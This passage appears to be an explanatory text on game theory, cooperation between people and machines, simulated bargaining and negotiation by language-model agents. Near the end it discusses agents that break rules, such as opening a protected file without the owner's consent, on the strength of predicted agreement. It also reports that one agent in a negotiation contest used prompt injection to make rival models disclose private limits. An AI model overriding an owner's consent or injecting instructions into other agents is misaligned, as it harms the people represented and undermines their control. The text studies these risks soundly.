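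S++ computes its experts from the description of the game before the first round. To find efficient joint plans, it maximises a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, using several weights. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the aisle, three of these weights produce plans with payoffs of (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Alternating between two of these plans adds the compromises (2.5, 2.5), (1.5, 4) and (4, 1.5). S++ keeps five targets, which range from the fairest plan to the ones that favour one player most while still giving the other its security level.

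Each target becomes two experts. One plays its half of the plan. The other also plays its half, but if the partner departs from the plan, it punishes until the partner has earned less than it would have by complying. In the aisle, a worker who barges once gets 5 instead of 3. Each shift of punishment then gives the worker at most 1 instead of 3, so one shift cancels the gain and a second leaves the worker worse off than complying. Three more experts bring the total to thirteen. One guarantees the security level, one is a "preventative" strategy, and one is a simple learning program that can adapt to how the partner plays.

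To choose among its experts, S++ keeps an aspiration level, *α*, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only experts that could earn at least *α* if the partner went along. It follows one of these for *m* rounds, earns an average payoff of *R*, and then replaces *α* with *λᵐα* + (1 − *λᵐ*)*R*, where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. S++ picks an expert that is good enough instead of continuing to search for the best.

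Suppose the robot starts with an aspiration level of 4, *λᵐ* is 0.9, and the worker answers barging with barging, so the robot gets only 1. The aspiration level falls to 3.7 after one such spell and to just under 3 after four. The robot doesn't consider the plan in which both are considerate until then, because that plan is worth 3.

S++ therefore tends to start with plans that favor itself. In simulations of Chicken, it first tried to make a copy of itself give way, then switched to fair plans when that failed. Against a program that never gave way, it learned to accept the lower payoff.

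S# is a version of S++ that can exchange messages. Each expert has a small state diagram that determines which phrases it sends from a fixed list. An expert that makes threats first proposes its plan and warns of punishment. It praises a partner who complies. If the partner profits from deviating, it announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and then declares forgiveness. Because the messages describe the expert that S# is currently following, S# usually does what it has proposed.

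S# also uses the partner's messages. If the partner proposes a plan, S# sets aside the experts that don't fit it, unless that would leave none that meet the aspiration level. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow through on them. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals, partly because people understand silence as a punishment.

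### How the algorithms compared

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod held a tournament for programs that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Anatol Rapoport won with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Crandall and colleagues tested whether such strategies also worked in other games by comparing 25 algorithms across the 144 types of game with two players and two moves each, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in a simulated evolving population. The table shows some of the results, where 1 is the best rank.

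| Algorithm | How it plays | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | switches between experts | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Bully | insists on the deal that suits it best | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | rewards cooperation and answers defection | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
| Exp3 | minimises regret about past choices | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | repeats moves that went well | 17.6 | 9, 25 |
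| Random | chooses moves by chance | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

Tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the full set of games. Methods that minimise regret, which are central to the best poker programs, did poorly too. The winner, S++, was the lead researcher's own algorithm, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length, so a lucky choice of measure can't explain its result.

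Bully's average rank is some evidence against the idea that fair strategies do better. The program always demanded the better deal, and it beat most of the others because many learning algorithms give in to a partner that never gives in.

### S# with human partners

S++'s success against other programs did not carry over to people. In a first study, people played S++ in four games of at least 50 rounds without exchanging messages. Crandall and his colleagues counted a round as mutual cooperation if both players played the Nash bargaining solution, with security levels as the fallback payoffs. People and S++ cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

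The researchers then tested S# in three studies with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. In some conditions, the players could send each other messages from a fixed list before each round.

These messages were cheap talk, meaning that they changed no payoffs and bound nobody. They still doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. This may be because repeated games can have many equilibria, as the folk theorem shows, and players can use messages to signal which one to aim for. Consistent with this, players reached two consecutive rounds of cooperation sooner when they could talk.

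S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated it about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many could not tell whether they were playing S# or a person.

Pairs of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Even without messages, they did as well as pairs of people who could talk. Crandall and his colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after it was going well, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest. This estimate is rough because it assumes that nothing else in the players' behaviour would have changed.

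### Sharing blocks

The moves in those games were simple enough to name in a message. In the researchers' Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set scores if its blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or have nothing in common, and an invalid set loses points. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) give the main outcomes in the paper's preprint. The players can settle for 18 points each, which is fair but inefficient. If one player takes all the squares, that player gets 40 points and the other gets 10. If they take turns getting all the squares, each averages 25, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

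Taking turns requires some trust, because one player has to accept 10 points before knowing whether the other will return the favour. An early version of S# earned considerably more in this game with people when it could send messages, although it ignored its partner's messages.

Whiting and colleagues used the same game, with small sums of money, to study human-robot cooperation. They first seated 20 pairs of people at a table for 15 rounds, without telling them the number of rounds. Ten pairs could talk freely, while the other ten had to play in silence with blinders hiding their faces from each other. None of the silent pairs took turns with the squares. Most settled on safer, equal sets instead and earned $0.67 per person per round, compared with $1.08 for the pairs who could talk.

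One talking pair worked out the logic of the folk theorem for themselves. They realized that taking turns was best, but the player who picked first kept the squares for three more rounds. The other player asked in a friendly way whether retaliation might help, and in round 6 prevented both of them from getting a valid set. The first player gave up the squares in round 7, and they took turns from then on.

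Pairs of S# programs, by contrast, often learned to take turns even without exchanging messages, and almost never chose the safe, equal sets. This is because S#'s aspiration level starts too high for it to consider a modest plan. Bullying was also more common among the programs than among people.

The researchers then had 45 people play against a robot arm named Tibor, which S# controlled. When Tibor gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in only about 25 per cent of rounds, and many rounds ended in fights that cost both players money. Cooperation more than doubled in every condition with signals, whether these were proposals or only facial expressions and remarks about feelings. When Tibor explained its strategy, people earned an average of $0.76 per round instead of $0.46, and the robot earned $1.04 instead of $0.76.

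To test whether people had simply disliked playing a robot, the researchers had a human assistant sit in the second seat and secretly pick the blocks that S# chose. The ten participants fought about as often as Tibor's silent partners had, and earned about half as much as people paired with ordinary human players. This suggests that the strategy was the main cause, although the samples were small.

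The results also show a drawback of using S# for this job. Across all conditions, Tibor earned $0.90 per round and its partners earned $0.61. Tibor proposed keeping all the squares for itself in 12 of the 22 games in which it could make proposals, while its partners made the equivalent proposal in four. A designer who wants the Nash solution has to make it the algorithm's target, because an algorithm that learns to maximise its own payoff will accept that solution only after trying for more.

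### The machine penalty

S# spoke in stock phrases, and its partners in the 2018 study didn't know whether they were playing with a person or a machine. Language models aren't limited to stock phrases, and in newer experiments participants are aware when they are playing with a machine. People who know their partner is a machine tend to cooperate less than they would with a person, which researchers call the machine penalty.

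Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether language-model agents could avoid the machine penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Before each round, each player sent the other two messages in their own words. Some participants played other people, and the rest played agents built on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

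The agents differed only in the persona their prompts gave them. A selfish agent served its own interest. An altruistic agent, which the researchers call "cooperative", aimed for the best joint result. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint one, with slightly more weight on its own. No prompt told an agent whether to cooperate or keep its promises.

The table gives the results for participants who knew whether they were playing a person or a machine. The last two columns compare them with participants who played other people. The gap in cooperation is in standard deviations, and the gap in broken promises is in Cohen's *h*, a similar scale for proportions.

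| Persona | How the agent behaved | Human cooperation | Broken promises by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | mostly cooperated, sometimes broke promises | 0.11 lower, not significant | 0.23 higher |
| Altruistic | cooperated consistently and kept promises | 0.52 lower | 0.47 higher |
| Selfish | mostly defected, often broke promises | 0.97 lower | 0.72 higher |

All three agents were good at getting people to agree to cooperate, but they differed in whether people then kept their word. Participants rated the altruistic agents as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, yet many exploited those agents.

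People's expectations of each other may be part of the explanation. The researchers paid participants a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in the same condition had cooperated. Those who played fair agents gave higher estimates than any other group, including those who played people, and these estimates were the best predictor of a participant's own cooperation. Participants were split on whether others had exploited the altruistic agents or returned their kindness.

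Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest with agents that broke a small share of their promises. This correlation doesn't show that designers should build machines that lie, because the agents that broke a few promises were mostly the fair ones, which also differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers hypothesize that people respond to a partner who cooperates but is ready to stop if others don't.

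S# had that readiness and could still keep its word, as it did, because it met the same partner again and could announce a punishment for the next round. Wang and his colleagues told participants that they would face a new partner every round, so an agent that had agreed to cooperate but expected betrayal could protect itself only by defecting at once. An agent could avoid this conflict by making its promise conditional from the start, but the experiment didn't test this.

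Because the partners changed, the study also provides little evidence about the folk theorem. It shows that people will cooperate with some machines even without an ongoing relationship to protect. The participants were students playing a simple game for ten rounds, so the results can't show whether a fair persona would sustain cooperation with the same person over months.

### Who gets the machine's payoff

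Unlike cheating another player, cheating a program may not take money from anyone. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 told participants nothing about where the machine's earnings went.

They then ran an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for them. The other player was passive in one version, but in the second had first made a move that either helped or hurt the participant. The table shows how often participants chose the less selfish division.

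| Other player | Who received that player's money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | that person | 29.9% |
| Machine | an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine | the programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | no information given | 14.5% |
| Machine | the machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | nobody | 9.4% |

Participants were a little less generous when a machine played on a person's behalf, and much less generous when no person received the machine's money. Those who were better off than the other player would give up about 53 pence to give a fellow human £1, about 31 pence if the money went to a person through a machine, and close to nothing if no person received it. In that last case, participants also did not reciprocate, neither rewarding the machine's helpful moves nor punishing its harmful ones.

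This matters for repeated games because rewards and punishments hold an agreement together. However, von Schenk and colleagues designed their games to measure what people care about, and the machine had no later chance to retaliate. A purely selfish person would still cooperate with S# if its threats were good enough.

When people aren't told who gets a machine's money, they seem to believe what suits them. Among participants given no information, 41.9 per cent said after playing that nobody got it, compared with 18.2 per cent of people who read the same instructions without playing. Some of the machine penalty in earlier experiments may therefore have arisen because the instructions didn't say who got the money.

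A machine that represents a principal has an easy and honest remedy. Ben's shopping agent, for example, can tell Ana that Ben keeps whatever it saves. It is less clear whether this works when the money goes to a large company. The "programmer" in the experiment was one of the researchers, whose share went into the research budget, and people may feel less generous towards the owner of a fleet of warehouse robots.

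## Implicit agreements and simulated bargaining

S# had dozens of rounds to reach an understanding with its partner, and one version could also communicate using a list of phrases. A robot and a worker who reach a narrow doorway together have about a second to agree on who goes first.

The psychologist Nick Chater thinks that most human agreements are implicit. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) argues that people continually settle who should do what, which actions are allowed and what a gesture means. They make too many of these agreements, too quickly, to negotiate them aloud. They also can't reach all of them by talking, because people who talk must already agree on what their words mean.

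In Chater's example, a woman at a conference sees a colleague arrive. She waves, points to her own name badge and gestures through the crowd, and the colleague understands where the registration desk is. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like an order to go and register. Chater concludes that a robot can't collaborate with people as an equal unless it can act on unspoken agreements.

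### Asking what "we" would agree

The reasoning becomes circular if a designer instead has the robot predict what the worker will do and choose the best response. The worker is also trying to predict the robot, so the robot has to predict the worker's prediction of a choice the robot hasn't made yet.

*Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a game called Hi–Lo. Two players separately choose "Hi" or "Lo". Each gets $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses Hi, but best-response reasoning can't explain why, because Lo is the best response to someone who chooses Lo.

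According to the virtual bargaining account, people solve coordination problems by acting on the agreement they would have reached if they had negotiated. Each player works out what "we" would agree to given our common knowledge (what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on), then plays their own part in it. In Hi–Lo, the players are rewarded only if their choices match, and they get more for matching on Hi. Nobody would argue for Lo, so both choose Hi. This avoids circular reasoning because neither player has to predict the other's choice before working out the joint plan.

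Private knowledge can lead the players to different plans. Suppose two people are about to move a table, and only one has noticed wet paint at one end. That person can glance pointedly at the paint, and once both have seen it, they would agree on a different plan. When it isn't obvious to both what they would agree on, people switch to real bargaining, which may take only a nod.

Virtual bargaining doesn't require goodwill. If a despot and a servant have to move the table, both know the servant will walk to the far end, because a real negotiation would have ended that way.

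In the formal version of virtual bargaining, an agreement is feasible if neither player can gain by departing from it at the other's expense. Players choose the feasible agreement with the largest Nash product, and the fallback is a Nash equilibrium. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to cooperate isn't feasible, because either player could gain at the other's expense by defecting, so the theory predicts mutual defection. But an agreement can be feasible without being an equilibrium, so it's possible to test virtual bargaining against standard theory.

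### The Boobytrap game

In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) designed a game for which the two theories make different predictions. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option. If both players cooperate, they get 30 points each, and if both defect, they get 20 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 10. The third option is to set a boobytrap, which is like cooperating, except that the player who sets it loses a point and a partner who defects gets −100.

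A player always does slightly better by cooperating than by setting a trap, whatever the other player does. According to standard theory, nobody will therefore set a trap, and without traps both players will defect and get 20 each. Two people who could talk would do better by agreeing to set traps, which would give them 29 each. The agreement isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by cooperating instead of setting a trap. But that switch wouldn't hurt the other player, and defecting would be disastrous for the defector, so the agreement is feasible.

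They could do better still by setting traps only some of the time. If a player sets a trap with probability *q*, a defector can expect 40(1 − *q*) − 100*q* points. When *q* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent, this is less than the 30 points from cooperating. If both players set traps just often enough to deter defection, they average almost 30 points.

Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played 90 games for money, each time with a randomly chosen anonymous partner. Some games left out one or more of the moves. The table shows how often players chose each move.

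| Player's options | Partner's options | Cooperate | Trap | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, defect | cooperate, defect | 7.5% | – | 92.5% |
| cooperate, defect | cooperate, trap | 86.1% | – | 13.9% |
| cooperate, trap | cooperate, defect | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| all three | all three | 69.4% | 21.7% | 8.9% |

Players set traps 32.5 per cent of the time, much more often than the 7 per cent needed to deter defection, and no pair in the full game ended in mutual defection. At that rate, a defector would have lost 5.5 points on average, which is enough to explain why defection was rare. It is harder to explain why players gave up points to set traps.

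Random mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because players set traps only 0.3 per cent of the time when neither player could defect, although a trap cost the same small amount. Spite is harder to rule out, because some players may have enjoyed seeing a defector punished. Misyak and Chater propose a test in which a coin toss decides the partner's move. Players can't bargain over a move decided by chance, so virtual bargainers should set far fewer traps, while spiteful players should set as many as before.

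The group's small size suggests another explanation. Players kept the same role throughout, so each had only nine possible partners and met each about ten times. A trap could have discouraged the group from defecting later, much as punishment does in a repeated game. However, one player in nine set a trap the first time it could deter a defector, which counts against this explanation. A larger experiment in which nobody met twice would help settle the question.

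### A mark that changes its meaning

Chater also describes experiments that he ran with Misyak and Noguchi on signals with no fixed meaning. One player, the sender, sees what is under three buckets. Each bucket hides either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many more. The sender can place one marker on a bucket, and the receiver then decides which buckets to lift.

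With one banana and two scorpions, senders mark the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, they typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers lift the other two buckets. The players can't build up a convention, because they get a new anonymous partner on every trial. They would have agreed to mark the scorpion, since that wins both bananas.

The reversal depends on what both players know. It becomes much less common when the sender knows that the receiver hasn't been told there are two bananas. If both know that the receiver can lift only one bucket, senders usually go back to marking a banana.

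A program that had learned "the marker means banana" from thousands of earlier games would lift the wrong bucket as soon as the numbers changed. But these experiments can't show how people settle conflicts of interest, because both players want the same outcome. Any theory in which people look for the best plan for the pair would make the same prediction.

### Why a machine might simulate a different bargain

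Chater has doubts about building such a robot. He thinks formal bargaining theory will be of limited use in everyday settings, where the outcome can depend on status, reputation, precedent and almost anything else people know. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that even the sale of a single good is difficult if the traders don't know how much the good is worth to each other. He suspects that a general account of how people reach agreements would be as hard to produce as an account of human intelligence.

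The other difficulty is that both sides have to simulate the same bargain. People can assume that other people know and reason much as they do, but a machine is built and trained differently from a person. If the machine acts on a clever argument that only it would think of, coordination gets worse, because the person will be acting on a different plan.

In 2023 Chater judged that AI was still very far from a genuinely social robot. His main example of a language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, which answered that the sun has one eye when asked how many it has. His judgement is now dated, and more recent models have done much better on a test of simulated bargaining described below. The convergence problem remains, because two excellent reasoners can disagree about which agreement is fair.

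### Fair agents that fail to cooperate

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in learning agents. In one of its games, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

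The utilitarian rule picks Bach, where the payoffs total 5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution is to toss a coin that both can see, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer alone. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but if the first player's agent is utilitarian and the second player's is egalitarian, they choose different composers every round and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

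This problem comes from asymmetric payoffs, which are likely when one party is a person and the other is a machine or a company. In a symmetric game, with payoffs of (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, any rule that treats the players alike could accept a coin toss between the two.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them in four games. Two of these, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, had only one obvious way to cooperate. The others were a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game and a new coin game in which the players had to collect some coins together, although one of them benefited more.

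One training method teaches an agent to take account of how its partner learns. The other is a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen fairness rule and punishes a partner that departs from it. Agents trained by either method usually cooperated with strangers in the first two games. In the asymmetric games, they did a little worse with strangers that had the same fairness rule and much worse with strangers that had a different one.

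In the new coin game, the researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under at least one of the rules. Two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82. A utilitarian agent paired with one that also cared about inequality scored 0.12. Tit-for-tat made things worse here, because agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

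Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent several acceptable rules instead of one. When its partner departs from the expected plan, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another rule on the list. If so, it picks a rule from its own list at random and tries again. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed rules. A utilitarian agent paired with one of these flexible agents scored 0.69. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no rule in common.

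A flexible agent that accepts either rule will end up following the rule of a partner that accepts only one, so each owner has a reason to give their agent a short list of acceptable rules. If both owners do this, the agents will again choose different composers. In effect, the owners are now bargaining over the rule instead of the outcome. Stastny and colleagues argue that flexibility always involves some trade-off of this kind, because a strategy that gets good results with partners following many different rules can't also be an equilibrium strategy.

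The simulations involved no people, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which a machine dealing with a person would have to infer. People also don't announce which fairness rule they follow. Roth and Malouf's bargainers shifted towards equal monetary payoffs when they could see each other's prizes, so even if a machine has a list of rules, the rule its partner follows might change with the information they can see.

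### When to simulate and when to follow a rule

Simulating a negotiation takes time and computing power, and often the machine could follow a rule instead. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose between the two in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that people should act on terms they would all agree to. In the "resource-rational" version, a machine approximates that agreement as well as its time and computing power allow.

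The best approximation is to bring the affected people together and let them negotiate. Simulating their negotiation takes less effort, and following a rule that sums up earlier agreements takes the least. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and is happy for it to go on late, the ban serves no purpose that night. A machine that understands the rule as a stored agreement could recognise the exception.

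They express the choice as a formula. For each method *m*, which leads to an arrangement *x*ₘ, the machine estimates the product of everyone's gains over the fallback and subtracts the cost *C* of using the method. It picks the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × Δ*u*₂(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ).

Suppose a machine scores each option by multiplying two people's gains and subtracting a penalty for using that option. Following a rule gives the two people gains of 1 each, with a penalty of 0.1, while simulating a bargain gives them 3 and 2, with a penalty of 2. The rule scores 0.9 and the simulation 4, so the machine simulates. Dividing the second person's utility numbers by four doesn't change what that person wants, but the rule then scores 0.15 and the simulation −0.5, so the machine follows the rule.

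Subtracting a cost removes the Nash solution's scale invariance, so a designer who uses this formula has to choose a common scale. The designer also has to exclude arrangements that leave people below their fallbacks, because the product of two losses is positive.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on the language models o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents that might break a rule. In one, an agent needs a protected file but can't contact the collaborator it belongs to. In half the stories, breaking the rule would benefit everyone and do little harm, while in the rest it would do more harm and slightly benefit only the rule-breaker.

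The researchers gave the models four kinds of prompt. One asked only for a yes or no. Another told the model to apply obvious rules, and a third told it to simulate what everyone affected would agree to. The last told the model to simulate a bargain only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule.

All four prompts gave almost perfect results on the stories where the rule should stand. On the stories where breaking the rule would help everyone, the rule-based prompt did badly. Simulated bargaining was nearly perfect on these but produced the most text. The mixed prompt came between the two on both accuracy and amount of text, and it helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

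These models could clearly carry out the reasoning when told to, a large improvement on GPT-3. But the researchers set the correct answers from the theory. They marked "yes" as correct for every story in which breaking the rule helped everyone, and in the bargaining prompt they told the model to look for mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas. The test measured how well the models applied contractualism, and nobody asked people in the collaborator's position whether they would have agreed. It also didn't test whether a model and a person would independently arrive at the same plan, as the players with the buckets had to.

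### Can hypothetical consent replace asking?

A simulated agreement can be useful as a prediction. If the collaborator can't be reached, the deadline is tonight and she has always shared such files, an agent has good evidence that she would say yes. She can also correct the prediction afterwards if it was wrong.

Her actual consent also lets her set conditions, or refuse for reasons the agent doesn't know or would consider foolish. The bargaining prompt removes much of that freedom because it has the model imagine rational people with perfect information who want to maximise mutual benefit. The real collaborator may refuse out of stubbornness, and she is entitled to because the file is hers.

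People's moral judgements seem to be sensitive to this difference. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews experiments in which a stranger offers someone a large sum to alter a neighbour's property without the neighbour's permission, for example by painting the house blue. Many participants found this acceptable if the payment was large enough to compensate the neighbour. They were less likely to accept it when the neighbour was described as unreasonable and unlikely to agree. In a related study, about a third of participants seemed to always simulate a bargain, a third always followed the rule, and a third switched between the two depending on the stakes. A machine that made exceptions whenever its simulation predicted agreement would therefore offend many people.

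Philosophers who rely on hypothetical agreement mostly use it to justify general principles. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One such principle might well be that others must ask before using your things, in which case hypothetical agreement would require actual consent.

Precedent matters more for software than for a single person in a dilemma. Levine and colleagues instruct the model to assume that its answer won't set a precedent, because people can renegotiate every new case. But a company that installs the same agent in thousands of offices is setting a policy. The collaborator might be glad that an agent opened this file and still prefer that agents never open protected files, since she can't check their judgement each time.

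Simulated bargains also reproduce differences in power. Le Pargneux describes five experiments about pairs of people who would both benefit if either one did an unpleasant task, such as travelling to a client's office. Participants' moral judgements favoured whichever person had more bargaining power. A machine that learned from such judgements would conclude that the photographer locked in to an online service would agree to a bad renewal, and she would indeed sign it. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but someone with poor alternatives can end up with a bad deal without any of these.

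A further reason for caution is that the machine may have a stake in the result of its simulation. Ben's shopping agent gains if it decides that Ana would have accepted a low price, so its simulation of her isn't neutral. Ana can easily answer for herself, so the agent should use its simulation only to decide what to offer her. An agent that can't reach the person should make exceptions only when the harm is small and reversible, and should tell the person afterwards what it did so that they can object or claim compensation.

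## Language models that negotiate with people and for them

Ben's agent can simulate Ana to decide what to offer her, but she will answer in her own words. She might ask whether he could wait until Sunday, or mention a spare lock. S# had a fixed list of phrases and could not handle such a reply, but a language model can. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Conversation matters because bargainers don't start with a list of the feasible agreements, and they often discover the best ones by talking.

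### Trading across issues

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the rent and the move-in date. The landlord gains 80 points if she gets her preferred rent instead of the tenant's, and 20 if she gets her preferred date. The tenant has to leave his old flat soon, so he gains 60 points for his preferred date and 40 for his preferred rent. They can settle each issue anywhere between their two positions, and each gets 0 points if they don't agree.

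| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Landlord's rent, tenant's date | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| Landlord's rent, halfway on the date | 90 | 30 | 2,700 |
| A quarter of the way to the tenant's rent, tenant's date | 60 | 70 | 4,200 |

Both sides do better if the landlord gets her rent and the tenant gets his date than if they meet halfway on everything. The tenant gives up 20 points on the rent and gains 30 on the date, while the landlord gives up 10 on the date and gains 40 on the rent. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling, and here it is also the Nash solution.

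Researchers distinguish creating value from claiming it. Moving from the first row of the table to the second creates value, because both sides gain. Moving from the second row to the third or fourth claims value, because one side gains at the other's expense. If the only issue is the price of a chair, the two sides can create value by making a deal, but the price only determines how they divide that value.

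A negotiator who splits the difference on the rent and then on the date will end up with the deal in the first row. To find the deal in the second row, the negotiator has to keep both issues open and learn which matters more to the other side. The tenant's agent can learn this without asking, by letting the landlord choose between two packages that are each worth 50 points to the tenant. One is halfway on both issues. The other is the landlord's preferred rent, with a date five sixths of the way from her preferred date to the tenant's. The first is worth 50 points to her and the second about 83, so her choice reveals her priorities without making the tenant worse off.

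However, the tenant can lose by revealing what he wants. If the landlord learns how badly he needs the early date, she can hold it back and press for the third row, which is worth only 30 to him. The information that helps two sides create value also helps each side claim a larger share of it, so a designer can't simply tell an agent to be open.

### A competition between prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) tested how agents built on language models handle both tasks. They modelled their study, published in PNAS in 2026, on Axelrod's tournament for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but entrants submitted prompts (written instructions for a language model) instead of programs. The 278 entrants came from over 40 countries and included students, academics and practitioners.

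The entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. The researchers then tested the prompts on the sale of a used table, which the entrants had not seen, to find out which prompts worked beyond the case they were written for. The entrants had five days to revise their prompts before the final round, and could also practise on a rental contract. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice over the price of a chair, twice over a rental contract and twice over an employment contract. Both contracts covered several issues, with room for trades between issues. Over the competition, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

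Vaccaro and colleagues judged the agents on how much value they claimed, how much they created with the other side, how satisfied the other agent was afterwards, and how few turns they needed. They also had a language model, GPT-4.5, score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and force), and a prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents did better on every measure of value, earning more points for themselves, creating more value, and leaving the other side more satisfied. They also asked more questions, which should help an agent learn what the other side cares about.

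But warm agents were apparently no better at finding trades. When the researchers looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth no longer had a significant effect on value creation, and in the negotiations with several issues warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. The warm agents' advantage came from reaching agreement more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal, but they talked for longer, and long conversations tended to end in an impasse.

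How much a negotiator loses by failing to reach a deal depends on their fallback. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 95 per cent of the time and gets 50 points from each, while a dominant one reaches a deal 75 per cent of the time and gets 60. If no deal is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 47.5 points and the dominant one 45. If no deal is worth 20, because another landlord has a flat free, the warm agent averages 48.5 and the dominant one 50. Warmth is therefore the better policy for someone with poor alternatives, but the competition can't show that it is best for everyone.

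The competition also does not prove that warmth caused the results, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. A cleaner test would add a friendly paragraph to a randomly chosen half of the prompts.

MIT Sloan describes two entries at opposite extremes. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on deals reached, value claimed, value created and the other side's satisfaction.

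Preparation also helped. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations had instructions to work through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep this reasoning private. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value creation and had the second most satisfied counterparts in the competition. Negotiation textbooks commonly recommend this kind of preparation, but people seldom have time to do all of it. Many newer language models reason before they answer without being told to, so such a prompt may give less of an advantage now.

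One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, which means sending text that another language model mistakes for an instruction. Some of its counterparts responded by revealing their private bargaining positions. The agent was in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking, but in a real sale its client would still have kept the money.

A designer can reduce this risk by not giving the language model the client's limit, so the model can't disclose it. The model in Ben's agent could draft offers and replies without access to his $160 limit, while a separate, ordinary program checks whether each price is acceptable. Ana's side could still learn something from which prices the agent accepts and refuses, as it could with any bargainer.

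### A market run by agents

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents trade its employees' actual belongings, whereas the competition's agents bargained over imaginary chairs for imaginary clients. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for a personal agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the office's messaging service, without checking back with the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

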